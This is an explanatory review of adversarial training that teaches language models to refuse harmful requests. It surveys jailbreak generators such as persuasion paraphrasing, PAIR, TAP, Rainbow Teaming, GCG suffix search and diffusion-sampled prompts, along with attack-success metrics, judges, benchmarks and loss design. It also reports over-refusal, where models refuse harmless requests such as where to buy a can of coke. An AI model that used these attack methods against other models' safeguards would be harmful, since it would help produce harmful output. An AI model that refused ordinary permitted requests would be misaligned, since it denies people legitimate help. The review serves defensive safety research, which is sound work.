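# Training language models to refuse harmful requests with generated adversarial prompts and low-rank adapters

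## Refusal, adversarial prompts and how success is measured

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually add refusal late, by fine-tuning, which means further training a model that already writes fluent text on a smaller set of examples. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. The model then declines most harmful requests that are plainly worded, but it may still answer the same request if a user rewords or extends it. A prompt altered in this way is called an adversarial prompt, or jailbreak.

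One remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial prompts in bulk and train the model to refuse those too. To save computation, many freeze the model's weights and train only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of small matrices whose product is added to one of the frozen weight matrices. First, a generator, often another language model, turns harmful requests into adversarial prompts. The developers pair each prompt with the answer the model should learn, normally a refusal, and mix in harmless prompts with helpful answers. They train the adapter on these pairs, then test the model on both attacks and harmless requests.

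### Why a reworded request gets through

A model that learns to refuse from examples can learn a rule that depends more on vocabulary than on what the user wants, because many rules fit the same examples. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Meta's Llama 2 chat model where to buy a can of coke, and it refused because it interpreted the question as being about illegal drugs. They attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to particular words. A model with this flaw should also comply with some harmful requests, since these can often be phrased without the words that trigger a refusal.

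*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) explains the weakness in statistical terms. Simply putting a request into the past tense, or translating it into a language with little training text, produces a natural sentence that lies just outside the examples on which the model learned to refuse.

Public safety-training data long did little to prepare models for disguised harmful requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in real users' jailbreaks, where a tactic is one way of disguising a request, such as opening with a disclaimer. The jailbreaks contained 6.3 tactics on average, compared with about two in prompts from three public safety-training sets. In the same study, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on safety data made up only of plain requests, both harmful and harmless, gave harmful answers to 1.9% of plain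 harmful requests and 57.5% of jailbreaks.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training is older than chatbots; researchers first used it to harden image classifiers. *MIXAT* (2025), which presents a version for language models, gives the general problem as

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\hat x\in N(x)} L\big(f_\theta(\hat x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

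Here $x$ is a harmful request from the training set $D$, $y$ is the answer the model should give, and $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output departs from $y$. The set $N(x)$ contains the altered versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the version of the request that raises the loss most. The outer step changes the weights to lower the average loss on these versions across the training set.

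The inner and outer steps have to alternate because training on the worst rewording of a request can make a different one the worst. Suppose the model refuses three rewordings with probabilities 0.99, 0.70 and 0.10. If the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, the losses are 0.01, 0.36 and 2.30. The inner step picks the third rewording because its loss is highest. The outer step trains the model on it until the probability of refusal reaches 0.80, which lowers the loss to 0.22. The second rewording now has the highest loss, at 0.36, so the next inner step picks it.

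The set $N(x)$ can contain paraphrases of the request, or the request followed by any string of a given length. It can also contain embedding perturbations, which are small numerical changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. The choice matters because training optimises only against what is in $N(x)$.

Nobody can carry out the inner step exactly on text, because a suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about $10^{90}$ strings. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap, searches that space approximately. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) report in *HarmBench* that GCG takes 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion weights. Methods that train on generated prompts therefore tend to replace the maximum with a sample. A generator writes a batch of rewordings, a filter may discard the weak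 ones, and the outer step trains the model on the rest. This gives the model many bad cases to train on, but may miss the worst one.

Hu and colleagues distinguish this search error from a coverage error. The formula averages over the training set $D$, but the developers care about everything users might write. A stronger search finds worse versions of the requests in $D$, but it does little for a request in the past tense if neither $D$ nor $N(x)$ contains anything similar.

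### Attack success rate and the judge

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests, or of adversarial prompts, that draw a harmful answer, so lower is safer. For a harmful request $b$, which benchmarks also call a behaviour, Mazeika and colleagues define it in effect as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(b,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,b\big)$$

The attack method $g$ supplies $N$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer to prompt $x_i$, cut off at $T$ tokens. The judge $c$ is a classifier or language model that returns 1 if the answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. A clear attempt counts as a success even if, for example, the code in it would not run, because otherwise an incompetent model would look like a cautious one. With older judges that only matched phrases, the choice of $T$ could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%,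 and Mazeika and colleagues fixed it at 512.

A model that resists one attack may fail against another, so at-least-one ASR measures the share of harmful requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeds. *MIXAT* applies this measure to a model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained against GCG. GCG succeeded on none of 40 harmful requests, but an attack that paraphrases requests with persuasion techniques succeeded on 65%. At least one of the seven attacks tested, which included asking directly, succeeded on 77.5%. Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little. Adding attacks can raise at-least-one ASR but cannot lower it, so results from different sets of attacks are hard to compare.

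The judge can move the number more than the defence does. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, checked six judges against the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and answers:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers flagged as harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
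| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

At these error rates, if a model gave harmful answers to exactly half of its test prompts, phrase matching would put its ASR at about 78%, Llama Guard at about 24% and Llama-3-70B at about 53%. The real error rates will vary with the prompts. HarmBench's judge, for example, was much less accurate on 100 harmless examples that Chao and colleagues had deliberately included. Even so, an ASR is very hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

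### Why attack success rate misleads on its own

Refusal rate is the share of prompts a model declines to answer. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, measured by the refusal rate on a set of such requests. Refusal rate and attack success rate (ASR) may not add up to 100%, because a model can also give an off-topic answer, or open with a refusal and then comply. Röttger and colleagues call the latter partial refusal and count it separately from full refusal.

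Suppose a test consists of 200 adversarial prompts and 100 harmless requests. Model A gives 10 harmful answers and refuses 4 of the harmless requests, for an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% and an over-refusal rate of 4%. Model B refuses all 300 prompts, so its ASR is 0% and its over-refusal rate is 100%. Model B is useless, but it would rank above Model A if they were compared only by ASR.

Published results include milder versions of model B. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, a model whose safety data contained only harmful prompts had an ASR of 0.2% on the project's jailbreaks, compared with 1.7% for a model also trained on harmless prompts. But the first model had apparently learned to refuse the style of a jailbreak, because it refused 54.4% of harmless requests written in that style, while the second refused 1.6%.

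The GCG-trained model of Mazeika and colleagues is a similar case. It scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, compared with 6.5 for a similar model, and they concluded that the training preserved general performance. *MIXAT* later reports that the model complied with only 33.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 98.8% for the undefended Zephyr model. A model can evidently score reasonably well on a general benchmark and still refuse far too many harmless requests.

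Over-refusal also doesn't reliably make a model safer. In tests by Chao and colleagues, Llama 2 refused more than 60% of 100 harmless requests, while Vicuna, another open model, refused 9%. Two automated attacks succeeded on 0% and 3% of harmful requests with Llama 2, compared with 69% and 80% with Vicuna. But an attack that combined a hand-made template with random search succeeded on 90% with Llama 2 and 89% with Vicuna.

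### What the four benchmarks contain

Most of the evidence on this method relies on four public prompt collections from 2023 and 2024. Hu and colleagues still used two of them, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, in 2026.

| Collection | Harmful items | Harmless items | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 behaviours | none | ASR | Mazeika and colleagues |
| JailbreakBench | 100 behaviours | 100, matched by topic | ASR; over-refusal on plain requests | Chao and colleagues |
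| WildJailbreak, training part | 50,050 plain, 82,728 adversarial | 50,050 plain, 78,706 adversarially framed | nothing (training data) | *WildTeaming at Scale* |
| WildJailbreak, test part | 2,000 adversarial | 250 adversarially framed | ASR; over-refusal on jailbreak-like prompts | *WildTeaming at Scale* |
| XSTest | 200 plain | 250 plain | over-refusal; refusal of plain harmful requests | Röttger and colleagues |

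HarmBench provides 510 harmful behaviours, and the tester has to choose the attacks that turn them into adversarial prompts. The behaviours span seven subjects, from cybercrime to copyright; 400 are text and 110 come with an image. Of the text behaviours, 100 refer to an accompanying passage, which makes the request too specific for a search engine to answer. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and forbid tuning on the test set.

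JailbreakBench pairs each harmful behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. Chao and colleagues call the harmless half a sanity check and acknowledge that some of its items are borderline. They took 27% of the harmful behaviours from HarmBench and an earlier competition by some of the same researchers. Hu and colleagues train on HarmBench behaviours and test on JailbreakBench, so some test requests may resemble training requests.

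WildJailbreak is mainly a training set. The same pipeline generated its training and test prompts, so a low ASR on the test prompts shows that a model resists new prompts similar to those it was trained on. The model with a 1.7% ASR on that test gave harmful answers to 14.0% of a separate set of jailbreaks written by people.

XSTest consists of single English questions, with 25 harmless ones for each of ten kinds that models may wrongly refuse. One kind uses words with a second, harmless meaning, as in killing a Python process; others ask about video games, historical events or fictional characters. Almost every harmless question has a harmful counterpart that differs from it by a few words, to catch models that comply with everything. None of the harmless questions is written like a jailbreak, so an XSTest score alone can miss the over-refusal that training on adversarial prompts is most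 likely to cause. The model that refused 54.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts refused 10.0% of XSTest's, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four kinds of data.

### Origins

The method grew out of red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults. In early 2022, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion weights, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. They suggested training the chatbot on such failures, which they called blue teaming, but left that to future work. Later that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks written by hand. *MART* (2023) added the fine-tuning. It started an attacking model and a target model from the same fine-tuned LLaMA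 model and about 2,400 hand-picked prompts, then improved the two in turn over several rounds. In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues moved the attack inside the training loop, using GCG to keep updating a pool of 180 prompts against the model as it changed. The models in all these experiments are now long out of date.

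## How the adversarial prompts are generated and filtered

Adversarial prompt generators differ mainly in how they use the target model, the model whose refusals the prompts are meant to bypass. Some never query it, some use its answers to improve the next prompt, and some need its weights. This difference largely determines the resources they need and affects whether developers can reuse a batch of prompts to train another model.

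### Rewriting from a list of tactics

The simplest kind of generator rewrites a request using a named persuasion technique, such as an appeal to authority. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) introduced these persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) and a paraphraser that writes them from a request and a technique. The paraphraser is GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on examples that each contain a harmful request, the name of a technique and a paraphrase that applies it. GPT-4 grades the target model's answer, but the paraphraser doesn't receive the grade.

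*MIXAT* makes training prompts with a variant of PAP, drawing at random from a list of 40 techniques. The paraphrases cost less than $1 per training run, but they are limited to techniques that the list's compilers thought of.

*WildTeaming at Scale* instead drew its list of tactics from real user conversations. The team started with conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful in two public chat logs. They gave the users' prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the 16,850 or so that drew a harmful answer, which removed most of the undisguised requests. After reading about 200 of these prompts, they named 35 tactics. GPT-4 then identified the plain request behind each prompt in the full set and every tactic it used, including ones not among the 35. This gave 105,438 tactics, which the team grouped by definition into 5,688 clusters.

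The WildTeaming program samples a few tactics and prompts a language model to rewrite a plain request using them. For the WildJailbreak training set, it sampled two to seven tactics per prompt, and Mixtral and GPT-4 did the rewriting. One classifier discards rewrites that are off topic, and another discards those that no longer contain a risky request. When a rewrite is discarded, the program tries again. This process doesn't involve the target model, so the same prompts can be used to train any model. However, as *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) points out, the program combines requests and tactics at random and doesn't use earlier successes to guide its choices.

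### Revising a prompt on feedback

PAIR and TAP, two attacks from 2023, use earlier attempts to write new prompts. In PAIR, an attacker model receives a harmful request and writes an adversarial prompt. The target model answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker receives its prompt, the answer and the score, and writes a revised prompt. This continues until the judge gives a high enough score or the allowed attempts run out. TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, writes several revisions of each prompt at every round and continues only with the most promising.

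In *MIXAT*'s tests, PAIR ran 20 separate conversations of three rounds for each request, or up to 60 attempts. Each attempt calls the attacker, the target and the judge. Few requests need that many attempts. *WildTeaming at Scale* found that PAIR took an average of 3.6 attempts to succeed against Vicuna and 9.6 against GPT-4.

These figures are for finding one prompt that works. Training data has to contain many different ones, and a loop that rewards success tends to return to whatever worked before. *WildTeaming at Scale* measures this with

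$$\mathrm{ASR}_{30}^{\times 5}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$ is the share of harmful requests for which a method finds $i$ different successful prompts in 30 attempts. Two prompts count as different if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. The results below are for Vicuna 7B on 159 requests from HarmBench. AutoDAN is an attack that evolves jailbreaks written by people, and perplexity measures how unlikely a text looks to a language model.

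| Method | ASR, one success | Average ASR, one to five different successes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 8.7 |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 9.4 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% | 13.7 |
| GCG | 89.9% | too slow to measure | 4,062.6 |

The four methods have similar scores in the first column. AutoDAN's score in the second column is about what a method would get if it found only one prompt for nearly every request. A developer who chose a generator by its ASR alone could end up with thousands of nearly identical prompts.

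### Searching for variety

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, make variety part of the search. They keep prompts in a grid, with ten risk categories along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspelling, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The loop has five steps:

1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random and a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
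2. A mutator, here Llama 2 70B, rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, and then rewrites it again to fit the attack style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the one it came from.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
5. A judge compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the prompt that drew the more harmful answer stays in the cell.

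The judge compares two answers rather than scoring each on a fixed scale, because once a prompt gets the top score, a better one can't score higher. A search can also learn to exploit quirks in a scoring model. To reduce the effect of answer order, the judge makes several comparisons with the answers swapped, and the majority decides.

The search starts from prompts that a language model writes for each risk category, so it needs no existing data. It then moves prompts between cells of the grid, because a disguise that works for one kind of harm often works for another after small changes. When Samvelyan and colleagues prevented these moves, either by generating every prompt from scratch or by rewriting prompts only within their own cell, the search found fewer successful prompts. With the moves allowed, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B after 2,000 iterations.

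The method needs far more computation than simpler attacks. Each new prompt takes two calls to the mutator, an answer from the target and several comparisons, yet a run ends with only 100 prompts. The method is also less suited to eliciting one particular behaviour. When it was adapted to the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, 1,000 prompts produced 66 successes across 41 behaviours with Llama Guard as the judge, compared with 14 across 11 for 2,000 prompts from PAIR. With JailbreakBench's own judge, the counts were 8 and 1, so the method still did better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

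### Searching token by token

GCG needs the target's weights. It takes a harmful request $x$ and an opening $\hat y$ that agrees to the request, and searches for the suffix that makes the target most likely to begin its answer with that opening:

$$\hat s=\arg\max_{s\in V^k}\;\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid x\oplus s)$$

Here $V^k$ is the set of all strings of $k$ tokens, and $x\oplus s$ is the request followed by the suffix. At each step, the program uses the gradient to shortlist token replacements that should raise this probability, then tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The tests in *MIXAT* used batches of 512 and ran for 500 steps. The resulting suffix is usually gibberish, which explains GCG's very high perplexity in the table above.

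This search takes up most of the compute in any training that relies on it. *WildTeaming at Scale* estimates that generating 30 GCG prompts for a single request would take about 15 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Training R2D2, the GCG-trained model of Mazeika and colleagues, took 16 hours on eight A100s. *MIXAT* estimates that this training cost $192, compared with about $11 for its own method on the same starting model.

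Including even a small share of GCG prompts makes training much slower. *MIXAT* tested using them for 10% of the training examples, with the search cut from 500 steps to 100. Training time on one H200 GPU still rose from about 2 hours to 16. GCG's ASR on Zephyr-7B fell from 12.5% to 2.5%, or from five of the 40 test requests to one.

### Sampling a prompt from its answer

Hu and colleagues start with a harmful answer and sample prompts that could have led to it. A diffusion language model can do this because it learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, so it can keep the answer fixed and fill in the prompt before it. An ordinary language model is poorly suited to this because it writes from left to right, and so gives the probability of an answer given a prompt.

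Hu and colleagues start with an existing set of harmful requests, each paired with an answer that begins to comply. For each answer, LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, writes 1,000 candidate prompts using a sampling method that Lüdke and colleagues published in 2025. Sampling doesn't require the target model's gradients or answers. Hu and colleagues then test the candidates on the target and keep the best 16.

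The diffusion prompts should resemble what people might naturally write before such an answer, so they should work on many models, whereas GCG's suffixes exploit the peculiarities of a single model. Hu and colleagues tested this by generating attacks against Llama-3-8B and trying them on five other models. The diffusion prompts succeeded more often than GCG's suffixes. They were also the most varied of the three attacks compared, with the lowest average cosine similarity between prompts, 0.18.

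Hu and colleagues don't report how long the generation took or how much it cost. Their training set covers 100 behaviours, so they had to generate about 100,000 candidates, and score the target's answer to each, to get 1,600 prompts.

### What training on the prompts achieved in 2024

Rainbow Teaming and WildTeaming then fine-tuned models with their prompts. Those models are now old, but the results show that the apparent gain depends strongly on the test.

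Samvelyan and colleagues ran their search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, which gave them 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse 1,200 of these, using refusals written by the larger Llama 2-chat 70B, and kept the other 300 for testing. After training, the attack success rate (ASR) on the 300 test prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, with GPT-4 as judge. PAIR's ASR on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to zero. Scores on a mathematics test and a general-knowledge test each dropped by less than one percentage point.

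They then reran the whole search against the fine-tuned model and reached an ASR of 39%, down from 92%. That is a large gain, but 39% is a much better guide to what a determined attacker could do than the 0.3% measured on the test prompts. The 300 test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts and targeted the old weights, so the model could refuse them by learning patterns common to both sets. The new search could find attacks that the training had not covered.

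Some of Rainbow Teaming's gain may have come with over-refusal, where the model also refuses harmless requests. The fine-tuning data contained no harmless prompts, and none of the reported measures counts refusals of harmless requests. A reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, scored the fine-tuned model's helpfulness almost the same as before, but good general scores can hide over-refusal, as they did with R2D2.

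*WildTeaming at Scale* reports a much larger experiment. The team fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B model that had no chat training on 300,000 general examples, after removing every refusal they could find. They trained a second model on the same data plus 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. Half of the added examples used plain prompts and half used adversarial ones, with harmful and harmless prompts of each kind.

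| Measure | General data only | With WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts | 71.0% | 1.7% |
| ASR, jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 14.0% |
| ASR, plain HarmBench requests | 59.1% | 3.1% |
| Refusals, harmless jailbreak-like prompts | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Refusals, harmless XSTest questions | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Over-refusal barely rose, so the second model had not simply learned to refuse more of everything. The fall from 66% to 14% is the best evidence that the training carried over to other prompts, although that test probably includes some of the same tricks, because WildTeaming's tactics also came from real users. The second model was also trained on 200,000 more examples than the first, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain, because adding three older public safety sets to the general data left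 the ASR on WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts at 67.7%.

### Training the attacker and defender together

These generators all stay fixed while the defender trains. In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward for its outputs, but they kept the target model fixed. Since 2025, several projects have used reinforcement learning to train the attacker and defender at the same time.

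In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single model writes an attack and then answers it as the defender. The game is zero-sum, so one role's gain is the other's loss, and training in both roles updates the same weights.

The experiment also compared this self-play with training an attacker alone, giving both the same 1,000 starting prompts. The attacker trained alone produced varied prompts at first, but they converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever the starting prompt. Self-play kept producing varied attacks. This is probably because a fixed defender stays vulnerable to the same attack, so the attacker gets no extra reward for finding another, whereas a defender that is also being trained eventually learns to refuse it.

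Other projects keep the attacker and defender separate. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes AdvGame, a 2025 method by Paulus and colleagues that trains two models on preferences between their outputs. The paper's own method uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of outputs and scores each one by comparing its reward with the group's average. If the defender gets too far ahead, every attack in a group can fail and earn the same reward, which leaves the attacker with nothing to learn from. To prevent this, the method first trains the attacker alone on tasks of increasing difficulty.

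Of the text-based methods, joint training comes closest to solving the min-max problem, because the attacker keeps adapting to the defender's current weights. But the defender trains only against attacks that this attacker has learned to generate, so beating it doesn't show that the defender can resist other attacks.

### Which prompts to keep

Most generators produce more prompts than developers use, so the prompts are filtered before training. The simplest filters check that a prompt is still a harmful request. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, the off-topic and low-risk filters left the attack success rate against Vicuna unchanged at 95.1%, but reduced the attempts needed for a success from 3.6 to 2.5. In training data, these filters also remove rewrites that have become harmless but are still paired with refusals. Training on those examples would teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

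Filtering prompts for variety may lower their attack success rate. Samvelyan and colleagues discarded about 24% of their rewritten prompts for being too similar to the originals. Without this filter, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts' similarity to one another, measured by shared phrases on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was putting the same few successful prompts in many cells.

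The third kind of filter keeps the prompts that work best. To test how much this matters, Hu and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3-8B on the best 16 of the 1,000 candidates for each behaviour and another on the worst 16. They compared the models at equal compliance with harmless requests, so that refusing more requests overall gave neither an advantage. Against the diffusion attack, the model trained on the best prompts resisted on 78% of harmful requests, compared with 39% for the other. Even training on a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%.

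So the prompts have to draw harmful answers, not just look adversarial. This makes sense, because training the starting model to refuse a prompt it already refuses changes little. But the comparison is extreme. The diffusion model's samples vary in linguistic quality, so the worst 16 out of 1,000 may include prompts that hardly make sense. Hu and colleagues do not report a model trained on 16 randomly chosen prompts, which would show how much the filter adds to ordinary sampling. They also describe the filter in two different ways, as a judge's score for the target's answer and as the probability that the target assigns to the harmful answer.

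The prompts that pass this kind of filter depend on which model it uses. When Samvelyan and colleagues tested prompts found for one model on others, those found for Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded 67% of the time against Vicuna, but those found for Vicuna succeeded only 3% of the time against Llama 2-chat. A developer who filters against a weak model to save time could end up with prompts that the model being trained already refuses.

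### How many prompts, and how different

Hu and colleagues also varied the number of distinct diffusion prompts per behaviour when training Llama-3-8B. Raising it from 1 to 16 cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, while compliance with XSTest's harmless questions stayed at about 40%.

They present this as support for a theorem about coverage. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the model's average worst-case loss over all the prompts that people might write to get a harmful answer, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in size, then

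$$\big|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the diffusion model's distribution of prompts is from the real one, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, for example, the two averages can differ by at most 1. A better sampler therefore makes low loss in training a better guarantee of low loss in use.

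The theorem doesn't give a value for $\varepsilon$, and nobody can measure it because the real distribution is unknown. The theorem also covers only unfiltered prompts from the sampler. Keeping the best 16 of 1,000 changes the distribution, so the bound doesn't directly cover the set Hu and colleagues trained on. The experiment is better evidence, but its training and test prompts came from the same sampler, though for different behaviours. The ASR in the main results is 32%, not 22%, for the model trained on 16 prompts per behaviour. That model complied with 46% of XSTest's harmless questions, so the lower figure may partly reflect a more cautious model.

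The number of prompts needed seems to vary widely. Hu and colleagues used 1,600, together with embedding perturbations, on a model that already refused most plain requests. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, where the starting model had no safety training, 2,000 examples brought a clear improvement, but it took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, for the model to respond appropriately (refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones) more than 95% of the time.

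The training set needs plain harmful requests as well as adversarial prompts. In *WildTeaming*, training only on adversarial prompts gave an ASR of 20.8% on plain HarmBench requests, compared with 3.1% when the training set included both. *MIXAT* reports a similar result with paraphrases. A Zephyr-7B model trained only on PAP prompts, which disguise harmful requests by paraphrasing them, had an ASR of 2.5% on new PAP prompts but 17.5% on plain requests.

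### Fixed prompts or fresh ones

Developers can generate all the prompts before training, or keep generating new ones against the model as it changes. A fixed set takes less compute, and others can inspect and reuse it, but it isn't updated as the model's weaknesses change.

The method in *MIXAT* adds embedding perturbations to plain and paraphrased requests, and normally computes them against the model's current weights. The paper compares this with a fixed version, which generates every adversarial example on the starting model.

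| Starting model | Attacks in training | At-least-one ASR | XSTest harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | regenerated | 15% | 74.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | fixed | 25% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | regenerated | 25% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | fixed | 55% | 56.0% |

Holding the attacks fixed made both models easier to break. (The paper's running text gives slightly different figures, 12.5% rather than 15% and 52.5% rather than 55%.) The difference on Zephyr-7B is only four of the 40 test requests, which could be chance, but the difference of 12 requests on Llama-3-8B is hard to explain that way. However, the fixed-attack version of Llama-3-8B also answered more of the harmless questions in XSTest, so part of the gap may come from the model refusing less in general. XSTest scores are also noisy. Three Zephyr-7B models trained with the normal method, differing only in random seed, answered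 between 63% and 88% of the harmless questions.

The comparison is weaker evidence about text prompts than it seems, because no version of the experiment fixes the text while regenerating the perturbations, or the reverse. PAP paraphrases come from a list of techniques and don't depend on the target's weights, so fixing them in advance should lose little. The perturbations are computed from those weights and probably account for most of the difference.

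Rainbow Teaming's second search is more direct evidence that fixed text prompts leave gaps, since it still found successful prompts after the model had learned to refuse the first set. Samvelyan and colleagues expected that alternating between search and fine-tuning would reduce the attack success rate further, but did not test this. Other methods compromise to use less compute. *MIXAT* describes one from 2024, Adversarial Tuning, which computes a stock of suffixes in advance and then refines only some of them.

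## What the model is trained to answer

Once developers have a set of adversarial prompts, they must choose how the model should answer them. The simplest choice is to fine-tune it on refusals. Several of the methods described so far also train the model away from the harmful answer and add a loss term to preserve its behaviour on harmless prompts.

### A loss with three terms

Mazeika and colleagues combined these aims in one loss when they trained R2D2, and *MIXAT* and Hu and colleagues use versions of it:

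$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\underbrace{\lambda_a\,\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid\hat x)\big]}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\lambda_t\,\mathbb E\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid\hat x)\big]}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\lambda_r\,R(\theta)}_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $\hat x$ is an adversarial prompt, $\hat y$ is a harmful answer to it and $y$ is a safe answer. $R(\theta)$ penalises changed or worse behaviour on the retain set, a collection of ordinary harmless conversations. The three $\lambda$ values weight the terms.

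The away term falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and the toward term falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. Lowering the probability of one harmful answer leaves many others possible, as *MIXAT* points out, so the model also has to learn what to write instead. But a model can keep both terms low by refusing every prompt, and Mazeika and colleagues found that they needed the retain term to prevent this.

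The right weights for the away, toward and retain terms seem to depend on the model. Hu and colleagues used 0.5, 0.5 and 0.45 for Llama-3-8B, but 0.3, 0.7 and 0.25 for Qwen2.5-14B.

### Why the away term needs a limit

The toward term has a minimum of zero, when the safe answer has a probability of 1. The away term has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero.

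The gradients show why this matters. Suppose each answer is a single token, and let $z$ be the score that the model gives a token before converting its scores to probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z}=1-p$$

For the toward term, this gradient shrinks to zero as the probability of the safe answer approaches 1, so the term stops changing the model once it has learned to refuse. The away term's gradient approaches 1 as the probability of the harmful answer approaches 0, so training pushes hardest against harmful answers that the model has already stopped giving. This can make the model's harmless answers worse, because the same weights produce them.

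The example below uses invented figures to show how training treats one adversarial prompt and one harmless prompt. All three weights are 1, and the retain term is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer to the harmless prompt.

| | Before training | After some training | After too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful answer | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of the refusal | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
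| Probability of the harmless answer | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Away term | −0.51 | −3.00 | −9.21 |
| Toward term | 1.61 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Retain term | 0.69 | 0.73 | 1.61 |
| Total loss | 1.79 | −2.16 | −7.51 |
| Total loss, away term limited to −3 | 1.79 | −2.16 | −1.30 |

The model in the third column is hardly any safer than in the second and much worse at answering the harmless prompt, yet its total loss is lower by more than 5. If the away term can't go below −3, the second column has the lowest loss.

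Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, set such limits on both the away and toward terms. Past the cut-off, they scale any further change in the term by 0.001, so it has almost no effect on training. (The formula in the paper has the inequality the other way round, which would switch off each term while its loss was still high. This is probably a misprint.)

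The best cut-offs are unclear. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the original values as 0.5 for the toward term and −5.0 for the away term, and reports that they made the trained models significantly less useful. It relaxes them to 1.0 and −3.0. Training then stops pushing the harmful answer down when its probability reaches about 5% rather than 0.7%, and stops pushing the refusal up when its probability reaches about 37% rather than 61%. Hu and colleagues found that removing the cut-offs made their models more robust. These results are compatible, because pushing harder can improve robustness while reducing usefulness. Hu's team also changed the retain term, which may have made the cut-offs less necessary.

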